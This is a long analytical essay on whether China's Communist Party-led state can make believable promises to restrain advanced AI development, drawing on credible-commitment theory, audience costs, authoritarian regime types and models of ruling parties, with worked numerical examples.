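# Can China's party-state make credible promises about AI restraint? Parties, legislatures and commitment in authoritarian states

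## What makes a state's promise believable, and who governs China

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it would hurt the promiser more than it would help. No court can reliably hold states to the promises they make to one another about borders, trade and weapons, so political scientists have spent decades asking which governments can make believable promises, and how. Much of that work compares democracies with authoritarian governments, and a smaller part compares authoritarian governments with one another. Both parts bear on China, which the Communist Party has ruled since 1949, and on promises of AI restraint, in which a state agrees to limit, delay or accept checks on some development or use of advanced artificial intelligence. Diplomats have only recently had to consider such promises.

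Few people who propose such limits think they could work without China. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, treats the United States and China as the main developers and suggests a regime built around an agreement between them, with each bringing in its allies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, also depends on the United States and China. Under either plan, each government would have to judge how far to believe the other.

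### The commitment problem

Suppose that State A and State B promise each other not to train AI systems above a certain size. If both keep their word, each scores 0. If there is no deal, they race and each scores −5. If A breaks its promise while B holds back, A scores 10. A faces no penalty for this, so it will break its promise. B can foresee this and does not believe A, so the two race, although both would have preferred the deal. This is the commitment problem, in which others do not believe a promise because the one who makes it will later gain by breaking it.

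Suppose A would gain 10 by breaking its promise. If the penalty for doing so is 6, A still gains 4 overall and will cheat. If the penalty is 12, A loses 2 by cheating and will keep its promise. The penalty has to be at least as large as the gain. If it is smaller, A will cheat even if it was sincere when it signed.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, derive the same condition from a formal model of a narrower promise, that the United States would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten another state's survival. A government in their model is either aggressive, and would gain from using such a lead, or restrained, and would not. The government makes its promise, and the other state decides whether to attack before the lead arrives. If it does not attack, the government then keeps or breaks the promise. The other state can safely hold off only if an aggressive government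 would lose at least as much as it gained by breaking the promise. In that case both kinds of government make the promise, so the other state cannot tell from it which kind it faces and has to rely on that loss alone. Patell and Guest leave other countries for later research, but nothing in the condition is specific to the United States. The result is useful to anyone dealing with Beijing, since foreigners can seldom tell what China's leaders privately intend.

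### When breaking the promise shifts power

One common answer to the commitment problem is that states deal with each other repeatedly. A state that cheats this year will want something from its victim next year, and the victim can refuse. But the prospect of future dealings does not help if the victim would not survive the cheating. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates this with two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot.

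Fearon then applied the point to rising powers. A state that expects to be much stronger soon cannot credibly promise not to use its strength, so its neighbour may prefer to fight while the odds are still good. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that large and rapid shifts of power explain this case and several others that scholars had treated separately. A small example in his terms shows how. Two states divide a yearly benefit worth 1. War would permanently destroy a fifth of it, and the winner would take the rest. The rising state has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war today, so fighting is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 a year to it and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to its rival. Both would do better with a lasting split that gave the rising state 0.35 and its rival 0.65.

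Next year, however, the rising state's chance of winning goes up to 60 per cent. Fighting would then bring it 0.48 a year, so it will no longer settle for 0.35. Its rival expects to be left with 0.52 a year from then on, which is less than the 0.56 it could expect from fighting now, so it fights now if it cares enough about later years. Had the chance risen only to 50 per cent, the rival would have kept 0.60 and stayed at peace. With these numbers, the rival fights if the chance rises by more than 25 percentage points. In general, if war destroys a fraction *d* of the benefit and the chance of winning shifts by Δ, patient states fight when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*.

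Neither state in the example lies or misjudges the other. Fearon was explicit that the two may understand each other's motives perfectly, and that the declining state attacks while it is still relatively strong because it fears the peace it will later have to accept.

Advanced AI may produce shifts of this sort. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building limits into AI hardware, describes how an early lead could speed the development of still better systems and so quickly alter the balance between states. In the first example, the gain from breaking the promise might then rise from 10 to 40. The cost might also fall from 12 to 5 because, as Patell and Guest point out, a state that has pulled far ahead has less to fear from the displeasure of others. They also say that such a decisive lead may never be technically possible. But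 a rival acts on what it believes, and one that is unsure whether such a lead is possible needs less reassurance than one that expects the worst.

Fearon noted that one way for a rising state to escape this problem is to limit the sources of its own strength before the shift in power happens. A promise not to build the most capable AI systems is an example, and it requires less trust than a promise to build them and use them kindly. But it doesn't settle who would punish the state for building them anyway.

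### Who makes the promiser pay

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, credits the economist Thomas Schelling, writing in the 1950s, with the idea that a state can gain credibility by tying its own hands, which means arranging matters so that breaking its word later would harm it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, contrasts this with sinking costs, which means spending money or effort at the outset, for instance by mobilising troops. Sunk costs can help to show that a threat is serious. Patell and Guest argue that they do little for a promise of restraint, because an aggressive government gains more from calming its rivals than a restrained one does, and so will sink the same costs and cheat afterwards.

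The best-known way for leaders to tie their hands is through domestic politics. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a public crisis in which two leaders choose from moment to moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down suffers an audience cost, which is punishment at home for not doing what he publicly said he would do. This cost grows the longer the confrontation has lasted. The audience may be an electorate, a cabinet or a politburo. Fearon expected democratic leaders to face stronger audiences and therefore send clearer signals.

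Audience costs are hard to observe. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, explain that if the costs were large, leaders would anticipate them and never back down, so nobody would ever see a leader punished. Punished leaders would therefore be rare whether audience costs were negligible or worked perfectly. A government can also tie its hands without a domestic audience. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if a participant reported a serious breach to the United Nations Security Council, the old sanctions would return after a set period unless the Council voted to keep them off.

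Most research on audience costs concerns threats, and its findings do not automatically apply to promises of restraint. A leader who threatens war and then does nothing has failed in public, and his own side may feel humiliated, whereas one who breaks a promise of restraint to a rival has perhaps made his country stronger. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary when the breach seemed to benefit the United States, though they also cite a survey experiment in which audience costs did make assurances more credible. The same doubt applies at least as strongly to officials in Beijing.

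The credibility of a ruler's promise also depends on whom he makes it to. When he promises senior colleagues that they will keep their posts, they can see whether he has kept his word, and they may hold offices from which they could bring him down. A foreign government holds no such offices, and his colleagues may gain from what it loses when he breaks a promise. Powell found that the same logic of shifting power applies in coups and civil wars as well as between states. But different people would punish the breach in each case, so evidence that a ruling party keeps its leader honest towards its own members is at most indirect evidence about his honesty towards Washington.

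A state can break a promise openly or in secret. If it announces that it no longer considers itself bound, other states can respond at once. If it cheats while still professing restraint, it faces a penalty only if somebody finds out. With the earlier gain of 10 and penalty of 12, open withdrawal leaves the state worse off. But secret cheating with an even chance of discovery carries an expected penalty of only 6, so the state comes out ahead, at least if it keeps its gain when caught. To deter secret cheating, the penalty would have to rise to 20, or to 40 if the chance of discovery were one in four. *The Closing Window* accordingly argues that restraint depends on states believing that others will detect violations and respond to them. It adds that leaders worried enough to limit their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the limits on others.

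Detecting violations is the hard part. Patell and Guest distinguish between checking that known systems lack the forbidden abilities and checking that there are no unknown systems. For a suspicious state, the second check might require tracking large quantities of computing power across a whole country to rule out secret data centres. A leader's colleagues or a legislature might make open withdrawal embarrassing for him, but they could do much less about a secret programme unless they knew of it and objected.

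### Types of authoritarian regime, and the Chinese case

When a ruler faces no competitive election, who could impose a cost on him depends on how he holds power. Researchers commonly sort authoritarian regimes into four types on that basis. In a single-party regime, a party shapes policy and controls access to office. In a military regime, the officers as a group shape policy and control access to office, as in Argentina between 1976 and 1983, where the junta removed three of its own presidents. In a personalist regime, such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq, one leader controls appointments and the security services himself, so he can find and punish colleagues who plot against him. In a monarchy, a ruling family holds power by descent. Real governments mix these features. Scholars have usually classed China as a single-party regime but now dispute how far Xi Jinping has moved it towards the personalist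 type.

Formally, at least, Xi owes his position to other people. China is a party-state, in which Communist Party bodies direct the state's offices, and a province's party secretary outranks its governor. Most of the figures below for the size of each body come from the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer*, a briefing for the United States Congress updated in March 2026. The account of who formally chooses whom comes from the party and state constitutions.

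| Body | Size | Who formally chooses it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party Congress | About 2,300 delegates | Party organisations across the country | Meets every five years and elects the Central Committee |
| Central Committee | 205 full members | The Party Congress | Meets at least once a year; elects the General Secretary, the Politburo and its Standing Committee, and decides who sits on the party's Central Military Commission |
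| Politburo | 23 | The Central Committee, from its own members | Leads the party between Central Committee meetings |
| Politburo Standing Committee | 7 | The Central Committee, from the Politburo | Takes the most important decisions |
| Central Military Commission | 7 when it took office in 2022 | The Central Committee; the NPC chooses a state commission of the same name | Commands the armed forces |
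| National People's Congress (NPC) | Nearly 3,000 delegates | Provincial congresses and special election councils, from party lists | Meets each March, passes laws and appoints the top state leaders |
| NPC Standing Committee | About 170 | The NPC, from its own delegates | Passes most laws and ratifies treaties |
| State Council | The premier, vice premiers, state councillors and ministers | The NPC | Runs the government as its cabinet |

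The Politburo Standing Committee is the small group at the top of the party, while the NPC Standing Committee is the working core of the legislature. A treaty on AI that needed ratification would go to the NPC Standing Committee. Its chairman, Zhao Leji, also sits on the Politburo Standing Committee and ranks third in the party, one place below the premier, Li Qiang. Senior party and government officials make up a third of the NPC's delegates.

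Xi has been General Secretary and chairman of the Central Military Commission since 2012, and state president, a post with limited duties, since 2013. The armed forces formally serve the party, not the country, so the commission controls them. By March 2026 the party had expelled three of the commission's seven original members and was investigating two more, which left Xi and one serving officer. The formal rules on who elects whom do not show whether bodies in this condition can still constrain him.

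The next Party Congress falls in the second half of 2027. As of March 2026, Xi, then 72, had not said whether he would seek a fourth term in his party posts. Patell and Guest observe that a promise can lose credibility simply because the people in charge change, or their aims do. Any long-lasting Chinese promise on AI would have to survive at least one such change.

Scholars disagree about whether a government like China's can make promises that foreigners should believe. Some argue that senior officials in a ruling party can punish a leader who breaks his word, so certain autocracies can make promises about as firm as those of democracies. Others argue that democracies make firmer promises because voters, courts and legislatures outside the leader's control can hold him to them. Still others think the form of government matters less than whether the promiser still gains from the deal and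 whether anyone would catch him breaking it.

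## The view that party elites can hold an autocrat to his word

Most scholars of international crises came to share Fearon's expectation that democratic leaders face stronger domestic audiences than autocrats do. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that these scholars had in mind dictators like Saddam Hussein or Kim Jong Il, who crushed their rivals and did as they liked with state institutions, and that such dictators are a minority. Most authoritarian leaders, she argued, need the support of a small group of senior people, who can withdraw it much as voters can. If foreigners know this, they have some reason to believe a leader who takes a public stand, because he could lose his position by backing down.

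If Weeks is right, the lack of competitive elections in China does not by itself make Beijing's promises worthless. It matters more whether the party elite, meaning the senior officials whose joint support keeps the leader in office, could remove him and would want to. Weeks tested the argument only on threats of force. She thought it also held for promises but left the credibility of treaty promises to later research, so applying it to them requires separate evidence.

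### What a domestic audience needs

Weeks sets three conditions for audience costs. People at home must be able and willing to act together against the leader. They must think worse of a leader who makes a threat and then backs down than of one who gives way without making a threat. Foreign governments must be able to see that the leader could face punishment.

Weeks gives two reasons why a politburo would mind if its leader backed down. An empty threat damages the leader's reputation abroad, so even colleagues who agreed with the retreat may want a successor whom other states will take seriously. It may also suggest that he is incompetent. She cites an experiment by Michael Tomz in which people disapproved more of leaders who threatened and backed down than of leaders who had made no threat. She sees no theoretical reason for senior officials in an autocracy to care less than voters do about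 credibility or competence, so she expects both audiences to disapprove.

She did not test this, and her conclusion is more cautious. She writes that scholars know little about what elite audiences want, and that these audiences may not care about things that worry democratic politicians, such as war casualties, open trade or international norms. They could easily be indifferent to a promise to limit AI as well.

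Visibility requires only that foreigners know senior officials have the means and the motive to punish a leader who fails, not what those officials think of a policy. A free press isn't necessary, because insiders will know when their leader has made a threat and dropped it. But the regime must have been stable long enough for foreigners to have watched how leaders rise and fall. Between 1961 and 1963 the London *Times* ran several articles on whether Nikita Khrushchev would survive as Soviet leader. Nobody had reason to write such articles about Kim Il Sung, who once purged seventeen of the twenty-six members of his Politburo. New regimes, even democratic ones, do poorly on visibility because neither foreigners nor citizens yet know whether people will obey the rules.

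### Why officials find it hard to act together

The argument depends mostly on whether officials can coordinate. Weeks compares officials who want to remove a leader to the players in a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a rabbit alone. No official wants to be the only one to move against the leader.

Suppose two senior officials both want a new leader. If both move against the current one, he falls, and each official gains 3 from having a better leader and more influence under him. If only one moves, the attempt fails and he loses 5. An official who does nothing gets 1 whatever the other does. Each does best by doing what the other does, and with these numbers he should move only if he thinks the chance that the other will move is above three in four.

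Talking should solve the problem by letting the two men agree to act, since neither gains by deceiving the other, but it is dangerous when the leader may hear of it. Officials then feign loyalty, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, and each sees only colleagues who seem loyal.

This is why control of the security services matters so much. If they answer to the leader alone, he can find plotters early and punish them more harshly. If the loss from moving alone rises from 5 to 17, an official must be more than 90 per cent sure of his colleague before he acts. It also becomes harder to be sure, because asking is now risky too. If the services answer to a collective body such as a politburo or a junta, the leader is less likely to hear of such conversations and less able to punish those who took part.

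Control of appointments works differently, because an official who owes his post to the leader may expect a successor to dismiss him. His gain from a successful removal then falls from 3 to, say, 0, which is less than the 1 he gets by lying low, so he will not act even if he is certain that everyone else will. Weeks gives the example of the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie, who picked many of his most trusted ministers from obscurity, so that they would have lost everything had he fallen. Augusto Pinochet in Chile moved officials from post to post before they could build a following. Weeks suspects that the two powers usually go together, since a leader strong enough to command the police can also decide whom to hire.

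A leader might also buy his colleagues off. Weeks has two answers. Officials who are free to organise can limit what he has to spend, as in Tanzania under Julius Nyerere, where the rules restricted the leader's financial discretion and capped officials' pay. And if he does pay for their loyalty after a retreat, the payment is itself a cost of retreating. The second answer is weaker, because a leader with plenty of money might easily afford the payment, in which case that cost should not reassure foreigners much.

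### The removal of Khrushchev

Her main illustration is the fall of Khrushchev in 1964. The plotters waited until they were sure of the KGB, the Soviet secret police, and had the support of party officials across the regions. They also waited for majorities in the party's Central Committee and its Presidium, as the Politburo was then called. In the terms of the stag hunt, they made it almost certain, before anyone moved, that others would join them.

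They could do this because Khrushchev had no police force of his own, and the KGB was independent enough of him that he did not learn of the plan in time. Stalin would have learned of it and could have had the plotters arrested and killed. After Stalin died in 1953, the party took trials and sentencing away from the secret police and gave them to civilian bodies that no single leader controlled, so a failed plot was less likely to be fatal. The plotters were also unlikely to lose their own positions if Khrushchev fell. Party officials from across the country elected the Central Committee, which chose the Politburo, so few of the plotters depended on him personally. Nearly all the top officials kept their positions.

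Khrushchev's case shows that a ruling party's senior members can remove its leader, but it is weaker evidence of why they would. He was removed two years after the Cuban missile crisis, in which he withdrew Soviet missiles under American pressure. Weeks reports that he was criticised at home for the withdrawal, but does not claim that it led to his removal. The criticism is a problem for the idea that a strong politburo would support restraint, because his colleagues were objecting to his giving way to a rival. Officials who can punish a leader for breaking an agreement with Washington can also punish him for making or keeping one.

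### The test on military disputes

Outsiders seldom see a leader incur audience costs, so Weeks looked at how other states react. If foreigners believe a leader will be punished for backing down, they should resist his threats less often.

She used the Militarized Interstate Disputes data set, which lists cases since 1816 in which one state threatened or used force against another. Her sample for the years after 1945 had 1,582 disputes. For each, she recorded whether the target responded with military action, and she took a military response as a sign that the target had not found the threat convincing.

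Weeks sorted the challengers mainly by the political scientist Barbara Geddes's classification of authoritarian regimes, which is based on a list of yes-or-no questions. Several of the questions closely match the argument, such as whether the leader personally controls the security apparatus, whether access to high office depends on his favour rather than on the party, and whether his relatives hold very high posts. Each regime goes into the type with the most yes answers. Weeks then added groups that Geddes had left out, including monarchies, new democracies and autocracies that had changed their institutions within the previous three years.

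Like earlier scholars, she found that targets resist democracies less than autocracies when all autocracies are grouped together. When she divided the autocracies by type, the democratic advantage over single-party regimes almost vanished. She then ran a regression that controlled for the balance of military power, whether the two states were neighbours or allies, how similar their alliances were, and what the dispute was about. From this she calculated how likely a target would be to resist each type of challenger in an otherwise typical dispute over policy.

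| Type of challenger | Predicted chance that the target resists |
|---|---|
| Established democracy | about .27 |
| Single-party regime | about .27 |
| Military regime | about .37 |
| New democracy | .44 |
| Personalist regime, including mixtures of party and personal rule | .48 |

A personalist regime was thus about 1.8 times as likely to meet resistance as a democracy or a single-party regime. These figures are estimates, however, and only those for personalist regimes and recently changed autocracies differed from the figure for established democracies with 95 per cent confidence. The range of uncertainty for military regimes included .27, so the apparent gap between them and democracies may be due to chance. New democracies did significantly worse in the regression itself, but their predicted figure did not differ from that of established democracies with 95 per cent confidence.

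Weeks did not find a difference between single-party regimes and democracies in how believable their threats are, but a modest difference could have gone undetected within the margins of error. Her evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that democracies do not have a clear advantage over every kind of autocracy than for the claim that a single-party state's threats are exactly as believable as a democracy's.

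The result held when she dropped countries with many disputes, including China and the Soviet Union, separately and in combination, and when she accounted for economic development and the target's own type of regime. Scores for how democratic each autocracy was did not explain why targets resisted some more than others, so personalist regimes were not just the least democratic of the group.

Another possibility is that personalist rulers meet more resistance because they are reluctant to fight, perhaps since they need their soldiers at home to guard against revolt. Weeks replies that one could as easily argue that such rulers worry less about casualties, because nobody can punish them for the deaths. Her reply is plausible, but both it and the objection are guesses. If the objection is right, her statistical results would still hold, but foreigners would be responding to a ruler's reluctance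 to fight, whether or not they thought his colleagues could punish him.

Weeks's treatment of mixed cases matters most for China. Geddes had coded some regimes as hybrids, in which a party or the army shares power with a dominant individual. Weeks counted all hybrids with a personalist element as personalist, because she reasoned that their leaders probably control appointments and the security services. Separating them from the purely personalist regimes did not change her main results. On her account, a state with a politburo, a central committee and regular congresses still belongs with the .48 group if one man commands the police and decides who sits on those bodies. Her data stop in 1999, thirteen years before Xi Jinping became General Secretary, and which row of the table fits China now depends on how far he has concentrated power, which is disputed.

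### Do the dispute data measure threats at all?

The main criticism concerns the data Weeks used, which most of the earlier literature shared. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) examined the cases in the data sets that scholars most often use to test whether democracies make more effective threats. They found few successful democratic threats, and few threats of any kind. Many entries record a clash or a show of force in which nobody demanded anything, so they provide little evidence about whether targets believe threats.

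They also objected that these studies judge a threat's success by whether the target responds militarily, which does not show whether the target gave way. A state might tell its neighbour to leave a disputed island and send warships past it. If the neighbour ignores the ships and stays, the dispute data show no military response, and a study like Weeks's counts this as a threat that the target believed. If the neighbour puts its forces on alert and then leaves, the same study counts this as resistance, although the threat worked.

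Downes and Sechser instead used the Militarized Compellent Threats data set, which Sechser had built for the purpose. A compellent threat is a demand that the target change something, backed by the prospect of force, rather than a warning not to act. The data set covers 210 such threats between 1918 and 2001 and records whether the target complied. Democracies' threats were no more successful than those of other states.

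This result supports Weeks's view that democracies have no special advantage in making threats, but it may undercut her explanation, which is that party elites and juntas can punish leaders as voters do. If the dispute data do not measure whether threats succeed, they cannot show that single-party regimes are better at making them than personalist ones, and she loses her evidence for that explanation. Audience costs may do little for any regime. Downes and Sechser leaned towards that reading, noting that few actual crises seem to follow the logic of audience costs.

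Defenders of audience costs can reply that a list of explicit threats is a biased sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state everyone believes and a state everyone doubts each have ten disputes. Six of the believed state's rivals give way before it has threatened anything, because they know what would follow. It threatens the four most stubborn, and one yields, a success rate of 25 per cent. The doubted state's rivals all wait for the threat, and three then yield, a rate of 30 per cent. Measured by its threats, the believed state looks slightly worse, though it got its way in seven disputes and the other in only three. Downes himself now makes a version of this argument about nuclear threats. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026) argues that the dispute over whether such threats work has gone wrong because it does not take proper account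 of this strategic selection. Also, with 210 threats spread over eight decades and several types of regime, a moderate advantage for one type might not show up.

Selection is also a problem in the older dispute data. Gibler and Hutchison (2011) pointed out that democracies rarely have disputes over territory, which matter greatly to people and are likely to escalate. Democratic leaders can therefore choose more carefully which crises to bargain in, and tests that ignore this will overstate the credibility of democracies. The objection is probably less damaging to Weeks than to the scholars she was criticising. She controlled for the issue at stake, and if easier disputes make the democracies in her sample look more credible than they are, then single-party regimes matched them despite that disadvantage.

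Another weakness is that Weeks, like nearly everyone else, inferred audience costs from regime type and never measured them. Ten years later, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco wrote that nobody had yet directly tested whether democratic or authoritarian institutions go with higher audience costs, because there was no measure independent of regime type. Uzonyi, Souva and Golder (2012), in *Domestic Institutions and Credible Signals*, had tried to get closer to the mechanism. They defined a country's "audience cost capacity" by whether there are alternatives to the present leader and how hard it is to mobilise against him. These are the conditions that matter in the stag hunt, and they can be assessed for any government, democratic or not.

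*Keep Your Enemies Closer* accepts that non-democracies can generate audience costs but attributes them to legislatures, arguing that competition for seats is enough to make a legislature an effective audience. This theory offers little support for the credibility of Chinese promises, because delegates to the National People's Congress come from party lists.

### From threats to promises

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) point out in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a coercive threat succeeds only if it comes with a believable promise of restraint. A state that says "leave the island or we attack" must also convince its neighbour that it will not attack once the neighbour has left, or the neighbour has no reason to leave. So if single-party regimes' threats did work as well as democracies', some of their promises must have been believable too, at least while the crisis lasted.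 An AI agreement would require much more, because the promise would have to hold for years while the temptation to break it grew.

Direct evidence on cooperation therefore matters more here than any result about threats. Scholars had argued that democracies cooperate readily with one another because their leaders are accountable, their policies are hard to reverse, and outsiders can see what they are doing. In *Autocracies and International Cooperation*, Mattes and Rodríguez (2014) argued that autocracies also differ from one another in these respects. A leader who needs a politburo's support can lose his post over a failed agreement and needs his colleagues' consent to abandon it, whereas a personalist ruler can quickly abandon it on his own. Using event data, which record what governments do to and with one another, they found that single-party regimes were more cooperative than other autocracies,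 as the argument predicted.

This fits Weeks's ranking and avoids the main fault in her test because it does not depend on military disputes. But event data count acts such as visits, offers and signed agreements. They show that single-party governments do more business with other states, which may be because others trust them, or because they have more to trade or like to be seen making agreements. A government could sign many agreements and keep only the convenient ones. To assess commitment, one would want to know how often each type of regime broke its word when it stood to gain, which these counts do not measure.

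Research on war and peace also supports this view. *Credible Autocracies* (Perry 2021) found that pairs of party-dominated regimes come into conflict about as rarely as pairs of democracies. There are exceptions, such as the 1979 war between China and Vietnam, both ruled by communist parties. More importantly, the finding is about pairs of party regimes, while an AI agreement between China and the United States would be between a party regime and a democracy. Peace between China and Vietnam is poor evidence of what China would do with an advantage over the United States.

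Ties abroad may restrain an autocrat as much as his colleagues at home do. *Autocracies and the International Sources of Cooperation* (Mazumder 2017) argues that autocracies start fewer military disputes as they become more central in the network of trade agreements. If so, some of the good behaviour that scholars credit to ruling parties could come from the trade that party-run states stand to lose. Foreigners should watch the Politburo if colleagues restrain the leader, but if trade does, they should make sure that China has something valuable to lose.

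Even where colleagues can restrain a leader, Weeks's mechanism gives them no reason to object to secret cheating. In her account, they punish him because other states have stopped believing him or because he has looked incompetent. If he secretly builds a forbidden AI system, his colleagues might know, but the country's reputation would be intact until foreigners found out, and a programme that was succeeding would not make him look incompetent.

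## The view that a ruling party makes an autocrat's promises credible at home

Weeks's evidence concerns leaders' threats to foreigners. Other scholars have studied rulers' promises to people at home, chiefly promises to reward supporters and leave their property alone. Several argue that a ruling party can make such promises credible, and China is one of their main examples. If they are right, at least some people have had good reason to believe China's leaders.

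### The ruler's debts to his supporters

Any ruler needs people to fight off his rivals and run his provinces. He promises to reward them, but once they have made him secure, he would be richer if he broke his promise. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a leader who answers to nobody can therefore recruit only limited support, and that he does better if he gathers his supporters into a court, a body that could bring about his downfall.

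Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, reduce this idea to a ruler and two notables over two periods. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a rival threatens the ruler in each period. Each notable decides whether to defend him, and loses 3 by doing so. If both defend him, he survives. If only one does, he has a 70 per cent chance of surviving, and if neither does, he falls. The ruler's survival through both periods is worth 5 to him and 4 to each notable. A notable who defends him twice loses 6, so each also needs a wage of 2, which the ruler is supposed to pay after the first fight.

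If the ruler pays both notables, he is left with 1. If he pays only one, the other stops defending him, and the ruler's expected payoff is 0.7 × 5 − 2 = 1.5. So he will cheat one of them, and since they can foresee this, they have no reason to defend him.

Now suppose the notables sit on a council where each can see whether the ruler has paid the other. If he cheats either of them, both stop defending him. Neither would carry on alone, because a 70 per cent chance of gaining 4 is worth only 2.8 and costs 3. Cheating would therefore leave the ruler with nothing, so he pays both. The council only lets the notables see what he has done and respond together, and has no power to make him pay.

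This works only for a ruler of moderate strength. If one defender gave him a 50 per cent chance of survival, cheating would bring him 0.5, and he would pay both notables even without a council. If one defender gave him an 80 per cent chance, each notable would defend him alone however he had behaved, so seeing him cheat would not help them punish him. Whether this applies to China depends largely on how much Xi Jinping still needs his colleagues.

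Gehlbach and colleagues find similar reasoning in two other models of power-sharing. In Beatriz Magaloni's 2008 model, a dictator delegates important powers through a party and elections, whose formal rules make it easier for his allies to check that he is keeping the bargain. In a 2013 model by Carles Boix and Milan Svolik, a legislature lets the dictator's supporters check that he is sharing the spoils of office as agreed.

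### A party that protects its members' investments

Gehlbach and Keefer (2007), in *Investment Without Democracy*, applied the idea to property. They asked why people invest in countries where no election stops the ruler from seizing the proceeds. Their answer is the institutionalised ruling party, whose members can learn how the leader treats other members, can act together, and expect the rules to hold.

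Their model has a ruler and a large number of investors, whose total is set at 1. The ruler first admits a share *s* of the investors to the party. Every investor, in the party or not, then invests nothing, a moderate amount or a large amount. The ruler sees what each has invested and decides from whom to seize a fixed sum. His victims then decide whether to resist, party members first and outsiders after seeing how many members have resisted.

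Resistance is safe only if more than a share *k* of all investors take part. If fewer do, each participant suffers a penalty larger than anything he could recover. Resistance also destroys wealth, so only a fraction *m* of the seized sum survives. The ruler keeps a fraction *q* of that, and the victim recovers the rest. A ruler who meets resistance therefore ends up with *mq* of what he took. Party members see every seizure from a fellow member, but when the ruler seizes from an outsider, only the victim knows.

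Suppose that only party members invest, and that each seizure is worth *g* to the ruler. He can seize from a share *k* of investors without meeting resistance, because his victims are too few to resist safely. This brings him *kg*. Or he can seize from the whole party, in which case everyone resists and he keeps *mqsg*. He prefers to stop at *k* as long as *kg* is at least as large as *mqsg*. The *g* cancels, which leaves the condition *s* ≤ *k*/(*mq*). The largest party he will spare from full seizure is therefore

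*s* = *k*/(*mq*).

If *k* = 0.1, *m* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5, then *mq* is 0.4 and the largest party includes a quarter of all investors (0.1/0.4 = 0.25). These numbers are illustrative, since Gehlbach and Keefer do not estimate them for any country. The table shows what happens to parties of different sizes if each seizure is worth 1.

| Party's share of investors | Ruler's gain if he avoids resistance | Ruler's gain if he seizes from every member | What he does |
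|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | Seizes from every member, since they are too few to resist |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 | Seizes from two-thirds of members |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Seizes from two-fifths of members |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Seizes from every member, and they resist |

At 0.25 the two gains are equal, and Gehlbach and Keefer focus on the outcome in which the ruler holds back. At 0.5 he does better by seizing from everyone, even though they all resist and he keeps only two-fifths of what he takes, so his promise to spare them is not credible. Members who foresee the seizure will not make large investments, which pay off only for people who expect to keep most of the proceeds.

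Even in the largest safe party, two in five members lose the fixed sum. The ruler takes as much as he can without provoking resistance, so members can rely on his promise only as far as they can punish him for breaking it. The party must also be larger than *k*, or its members cannot threaten him.

A ruling party's rules protect its members only when members expect one another to invest and outsiders to stay out. If everyone expects nobody else to invest, anyone who does will be an isolated victim, and nobody invests, whatever the rules are. So a ruler cannot make his promises credible just by founding a party with the right rules. Once members do hold these expectations, Gehlbach and Keefer argue, the arrangement enforces itself. If the ruler closed the channels through which members learn of one another's treatment, they would expect him to seize assets from all of them and would resist.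 He therefore keeps the channels open, even though members could use them to organise against him.

### Why outsiders get no protection

Gehlbach and Keefer prove that, in their model, the ruler always seizes from every outsider who has invested. If outsiders expected him to seize from only half of them, he could seize from one more without anyone noticing, because the new victim would think he was one of the unlucky half and nobody else would see the seizure. The same is true of each further victim, until none is left. If outsiders expected him to spare them all, a victim would know that something was wrong and might resist. But party members would still see nothing, and the ruler would keep at least part of what he took.

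In this model, outsiders therefore expect seizure and invest nothing, which helps make the ruler's promise to party members credible. Suppose the party makes up 0.25 of investors and outsiders amounting to another 0.3 also invest. The ruler seizes from all the outsiders, as he always would. Their share exceeds *k*, so they resist, and since he faces resistance anyway, he has no reason to spare the members.

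The proof depends on outsiders being unable to see one another's losses. Gehlbach and Keefer accept that if outsiders could learn something about how others were treated, the ruler might spare some of them, because each further seizure would make it more likely that enough people noticed and resisted.

### The Chinese party after Mao

Their main evidence is China. Mao Zedong, they write, discouraged party members from coordinating. During the Cultural Revolution he used the Red Guards, who answered to him and stood outside the party hierarchy, to attack his opponents in the party. Many thousands of officials were demoted, imprisoned or sent to the countryside. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping abolished the Red Guards, introduced retirement rules for almost 20 million officials, and from 1980 set up a system of promotion and appraisal based on rules and collective decisions.

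These reforms let officials see how the party treated their colleagues. Officials appraised one another, and by 1983 the party had set concrete criteria, such as output and investment, that anyone could compare with a colleague's promotion or dismissal. The party also circulated its internal news reports more widely. Under Mao, only the central leadership received the most sensitive reports, but provincial leaders began to receive them in the 1980s.

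In the same decade, local officials invested heavily in township and village enterprises, firms that local governments owned and often leased to private managers. The officials had no formal guarantee that higher levels of government would not tax away the profits, and they could have paid them out to themselves, their families or local workers. Gehlbach and Keefer argue that the officials reinvested the profits because the new party institutions made the leadership's promises to them credible.

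Other scholars explain the investment by fiscal reforms of 1980 that let local governments keep all revenue above a set amount. Gehlbach and Keefer reply that the central government reversed these reforms in the early 1990s, and that private investment then accelerated. The reply is only partly convincing, because township enterprises lost ground over the same years. The growth came increasingly from investors without party connections, who should not have invested at all according to the basic model. Gehlbach and Keefer say that these outsiders had become better informed by then, but their theory can then fit outsiders either investing or staying out, depending on how much one thinks they knew.

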